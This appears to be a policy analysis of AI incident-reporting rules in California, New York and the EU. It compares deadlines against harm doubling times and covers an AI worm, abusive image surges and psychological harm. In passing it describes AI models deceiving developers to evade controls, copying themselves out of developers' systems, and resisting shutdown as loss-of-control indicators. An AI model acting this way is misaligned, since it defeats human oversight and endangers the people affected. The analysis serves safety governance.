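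California's law sets a higher threshold of harm for reporting stolen weights than the study suggests. Gomez and colleagues cite a definition that covers stolen weights once they have led to death, injury or property damage. In the full text of the law, given in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that definition is in the section protecting whistleblowers. The reporting duty has its own definition, which requires death or bodily injury. If someone used stolen weights to run a worm that only damaged computers, the theft would not be reportable under the heading of stolen weights.

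Another pattern is assessing incidents one at a time. An assessor who scored a million Grok images separately would rate each one as moderately severe. The EU avoids this by requiring financial companies to combine computer incidents that share a root cause.

Legal thresholds can also be impractical. One EU criterion is a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and a developer would have to translate that into something it can observe in its own data. California's threshold for a catastrophe is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. This is easy to test but high, so a breach that caused psychological harm among 10,000 users could fall below it.

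Finally, rules written for separate events are a poor fit for continuous harm. According to OpenAI figures cited by Gomez and colleagues, about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. There is no first day to report, and a trigger based on the scale of harm would always be met.

One proposal for such harms is to watch for abnormal change, as banks do when they compare fraud losses with a set tolerance. Developers would first agree on categories of harm, measure them continuously, and then set the increase that requires a report. No AI framework does this yet. Developers hold most of the data and have the least incentive to report, and too few incidents have been recorded to establish a baseline for most harms.

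Ten incidents can show that a kind of failure exists, but not how common it is. Gomez and colleagues chose the incidents to cover different risks, and they accept that other assessors might have judged some incidents differently. They didn't run the framework on a large number of ordinary incidents, so its false-alarm rate is unknown. None of the ten involved a harm that spread by copying itself.

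The paper's result for the Grok images and the psychological harm is also hard to follow. It reports that both passed the severity test, which requires Level 4, once the assessors had grouped the cases, but that neither reached Level 4 in any single category on the scale's quantified descriptions. The escalations therefore seem to rest partly on the assessors' judgment.

The treatment of speed is a bigger weakness for self-amplifying harm. Gomez and colleagues considered making speed of spread a separate criterion, but folded it into the one on borders because they thought it affected urgency and not the decision to escalate. Yet two outbreaks with the same number of cases can leave very different amounts of time to respond, and perhaps only the faster one needs international help at once.

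### What the laws require

California and New York define a reportable "critical safety incident" in the same four ways. Three require harm: death or injury from stolen or altered weights, death or injury from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

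Both laws apply to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026 and sets a 15-day reporting deadline. An earlier Californian bill, which the governor vetoed, would have set a 72-hour deadline, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, also sets a 72-hour deadline.

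The New York deadline also starts earlier. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives a developer 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred, or from learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. California's 15 days run from discovery of the incident, which gives a developer more room to argue that it hasn't discovered one yet.

Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. This is of limited help with weak signals, because the event must already be a critical safety incident. If a worm is about to reach a hospital but has injured nobody, neither state's 24-hour deadline applies unless the event meets one of the other definitions of a critical safety incident.

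*Article 73* of the EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment or credit scoring, to report an incident as soon as they establish a likely causal link between it and their system. They must report at most 15 days after they, or in some cases the organisation using the system, become aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

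These duties were due to start in August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). In July 2026, however, the EU postponed its high-risk rules. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for most uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* does not list Article 73 among the postponed parts, but it does list the rules on which systems count as high-risk, so Article 73 will apply to hardly anyone until those rules take effect.

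Companies that provide general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate obligations, which began on 2 August 2025 according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines*. The EU's code of practice sets out how companies that sign it can meet these obligations. For models that pose systemic risk, act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists four deadlines for initial reports, followed by updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

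| Rule | Applies from | Deadline | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | Discovery |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | Determination or reasonable belief; discovery of the danger |
| EU, high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread infringement | Awareness of the incident |
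| EU code, general-purpose models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 (underlying obligations) | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 for critical infrastructure | For deaths and infrastructure, reasonable suspicion that the model was the cause is enough |

The code's five-day reporting deadline covers the removal of model weights. According to act legal's summary, it applies to the breach whether or not anyone is hurt. Of all these rules, it comes closest to an event-type trigger for an AI system that copies itself out of a developer's systems.

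### Deadlines in doublings

The table shows how much a harm grows before each deadline, for three doubling times.

| Deadline | Growth at T = 1 day | Growth at T = 3 days | Growth at T = 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 2-fold | 1.3-fold | 2% |
| 2 days | 4-fold | 1.6-fold | 5% |
| 72 hours | 8-fold | 2-fold | 7% |
| 5 days | 32-fold | 3.2-fold | 12% |
| 10 days | 1,024-fold | 10-fold | 26% |
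| 15 days | 32,768-fold | 32-fold | 41% |

Any of these deadlines is short enough for a harm that doubles every month. But a harm that doubles daily grows 4,096-fold in the 12 days between New York's 72-hour deadline and California's 15-day one. Some harms spread too fast for any of the deadlines. The Code Red worm infected almost 360,000 computers in 14 hours, so even a report filed within 24 hours could have arrived after most of the damage.

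If outside responders learn about the harm only from the report, the time taken to report it shortens their response window. The team in the earlier example needs seven days to start and can then remove 500 cases a day. If the developer notices the harm at 200 cases and cases double every three days, the window is 3.3 days. A report after 72 hours leaves the team about seven hours to spare. A report after 15 days arrives when there are 6,400 cases, three times the team's control limit.

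These deadlines apply only to reporting, so a developer can close accounts or withdraw a model within the first hour and send the report two weeks later. The harm grows as the table shows only if nobody slows it in the meantime. That is unlikely if the harm depends on the developer's own servers, but quite possible if copies of the model are running on other people's machines. A late report does the most damage in the second case, because network operators and other companies could have acted if they had known.

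Article 73 also gives the authority seven days after receiving a report to take appropriate measures. Together with the 15-day reporting deadline, this makes 22 days, during which a harm that doubles every three days grows 161-fold. The provider must investigate and take corrective action without delay after reporting, and it can start earlier.

A prompt report may still leave out the doubling time, which is the most useful number. Reports under the Californian and New York laws must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. Neither law requires counts of cases on different days, although two reliable counts would give a first estimate of the doubling time. Both laws let developers amend a report later, and the EU accepts an incomplete first report, so developers don't need to wait for missing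 information before reporting.

### Notification from the first case

Public health has used event-type triggers for decades. Under the International Health Regulations, the World Health Organization's rules on disease outbreaks, a country must report any case of smallpox, SARS or a new influenza that spreads among people. Gomez and colleagues based their list for immediate escalation on this precedent. If such a rule had been in force in January 1976, the United States would have had to report the swine flu outbreak at Fort Dix, a step much easier to reverse than a vaccination campaign.

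The rule works for these diseases because a laboratory can identify a case, and cases are so rare that almost every confirmed one matters. An AI list would need events with the same properties. A working copy of a model on a computer whose owner never installed it might qualify, since investigators could examine the machine and such copies should be very rare.

Deception by a model is less suitable as a reporting trigger, because researchers often produce it on purpose. California and New York therefore exclude tests designed to provoke it and require a material increase in catastrophic risk. But someone must then judge the risk before reporting, which may remove the advantage of acting on the first case.

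### A warning scale for loss of control

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has proposed a scale for the gradual loss of human control over AI. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) describes five warning levels above a baseline of zero, based on seven indicators including deception, resistance to shutdown and unauthorised acquisition of resources.

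| Level | Main signs |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators anywhere |
| 1 | Indicators only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings of the same indicator |
| 3 | Consistent patterns across several real uses, or indicators becoming more frequent |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, deliberate concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls fail and corrective measures don't work |

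Measurable harm first appears at Level 4, so a government that waited for it would miss three earlier levels of warning. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Verma says the ability to change course may start to break down at that level. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that by then the systems may already be in use at scale, and people may have too little time to intervene after detecting the problem.

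However, the scale does not define "isolated" or "widespread" with numbers. If 10 incidents counted as isolated, 100 as a pattern and 10,000 as widespread, a harm that doubled daily would go from isolated to widespread in ten days. A committee that met once a month could miss Level 3 altogether.

No one has to act when the level changes, so the scale becomes a trigger only if a government or company attaches duties to it. Someone also has to set the level. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues decline to name the current level, although they report all seven indicators and some incidents in real use, which rules out Levels 0 and 1 by their own definitions.

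### A worm, a surge of images and a slow psychological harm

| | AI worm | Surge of abusive images | Slow psychological harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed harm | Late, if injuries are rare | Immediate if abuse counts as harm; otherwise perhaps never | Late, because the cause is hard to prove |
| Size | Early only if the threshold is low and companies pool their counts | Within hours | Permanently on |
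| Rate of change | Early, with good monitoring | Within about an hour | Best choice, if the baseline is stable |
| Event type | At the first recognised case | At the first recognised image | No obvious event |

For the worm, an event-type trigger is the best option, with a rate-of-change trigger as a backup in case nobody recognises the first infections. The legal duties fit this case badly because they fall on developers of very large models. The worms in the experiments could run on models small enough for one GPU or a group of TV boxes, and those models probably took far less than 10^26 operations to train. California encourages reports about smaller models but doesn't require them. If the model runs on private machines, its developer may not know about the worm, and the first useful report would have to come from a victim. Both states let members of the public report incidents.

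The image surge was probably a jump followed by a plateau, and almost any trigger that counted images would have caught it. At the peak rate of about 6,700 images an hour, users would have reached a threshold of 10,000 in an hour and a half. If that rate had lasted, they would have made 2.4 million images in 15 days and about 480,000 in 72 hours. Shortening the reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours therefore cuts the number of images made before the deadline by a factor of five, compared with a factor of 4,096 for the harm that doubles daily.

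The Californian and New York incident definitions depend largely on death, injury or catastrophic loss, so even millions of non-consensual intimate images might never have been reportable. According to Orrick, the EU's July 2026 amendments ban AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, starting on 2 December 2026. The ban also covers systems that could foreseeably make such images and whose provider has no reasonable safeguards. A regulator can enforce it without waiting for a certain number of images.

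Psychological harm may have no fast feedback loop. If it doubled in a year, it would grow by only 3 per cent in 15 days, so a shorter deadline would gain almost nothing. The difficulty is deciding what to report. With about 500,000 affected users a week, if users were affected independently, chance would move the count by only about 700, and a rise of 1 per cent would stand out clearly. But a small change in how the company classifies conversations could move the count by more than that. Gomez and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic measure overlapping but different things, so their figures can't simply be added.

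The baseline also has to stay fixed. A harm that doubles in a year rises by about 6 per cent a month, so an alarm set at 10 per cent above the previous month would never go off. An alarm set at 10 per cent above the starting level would go off in less than two months.
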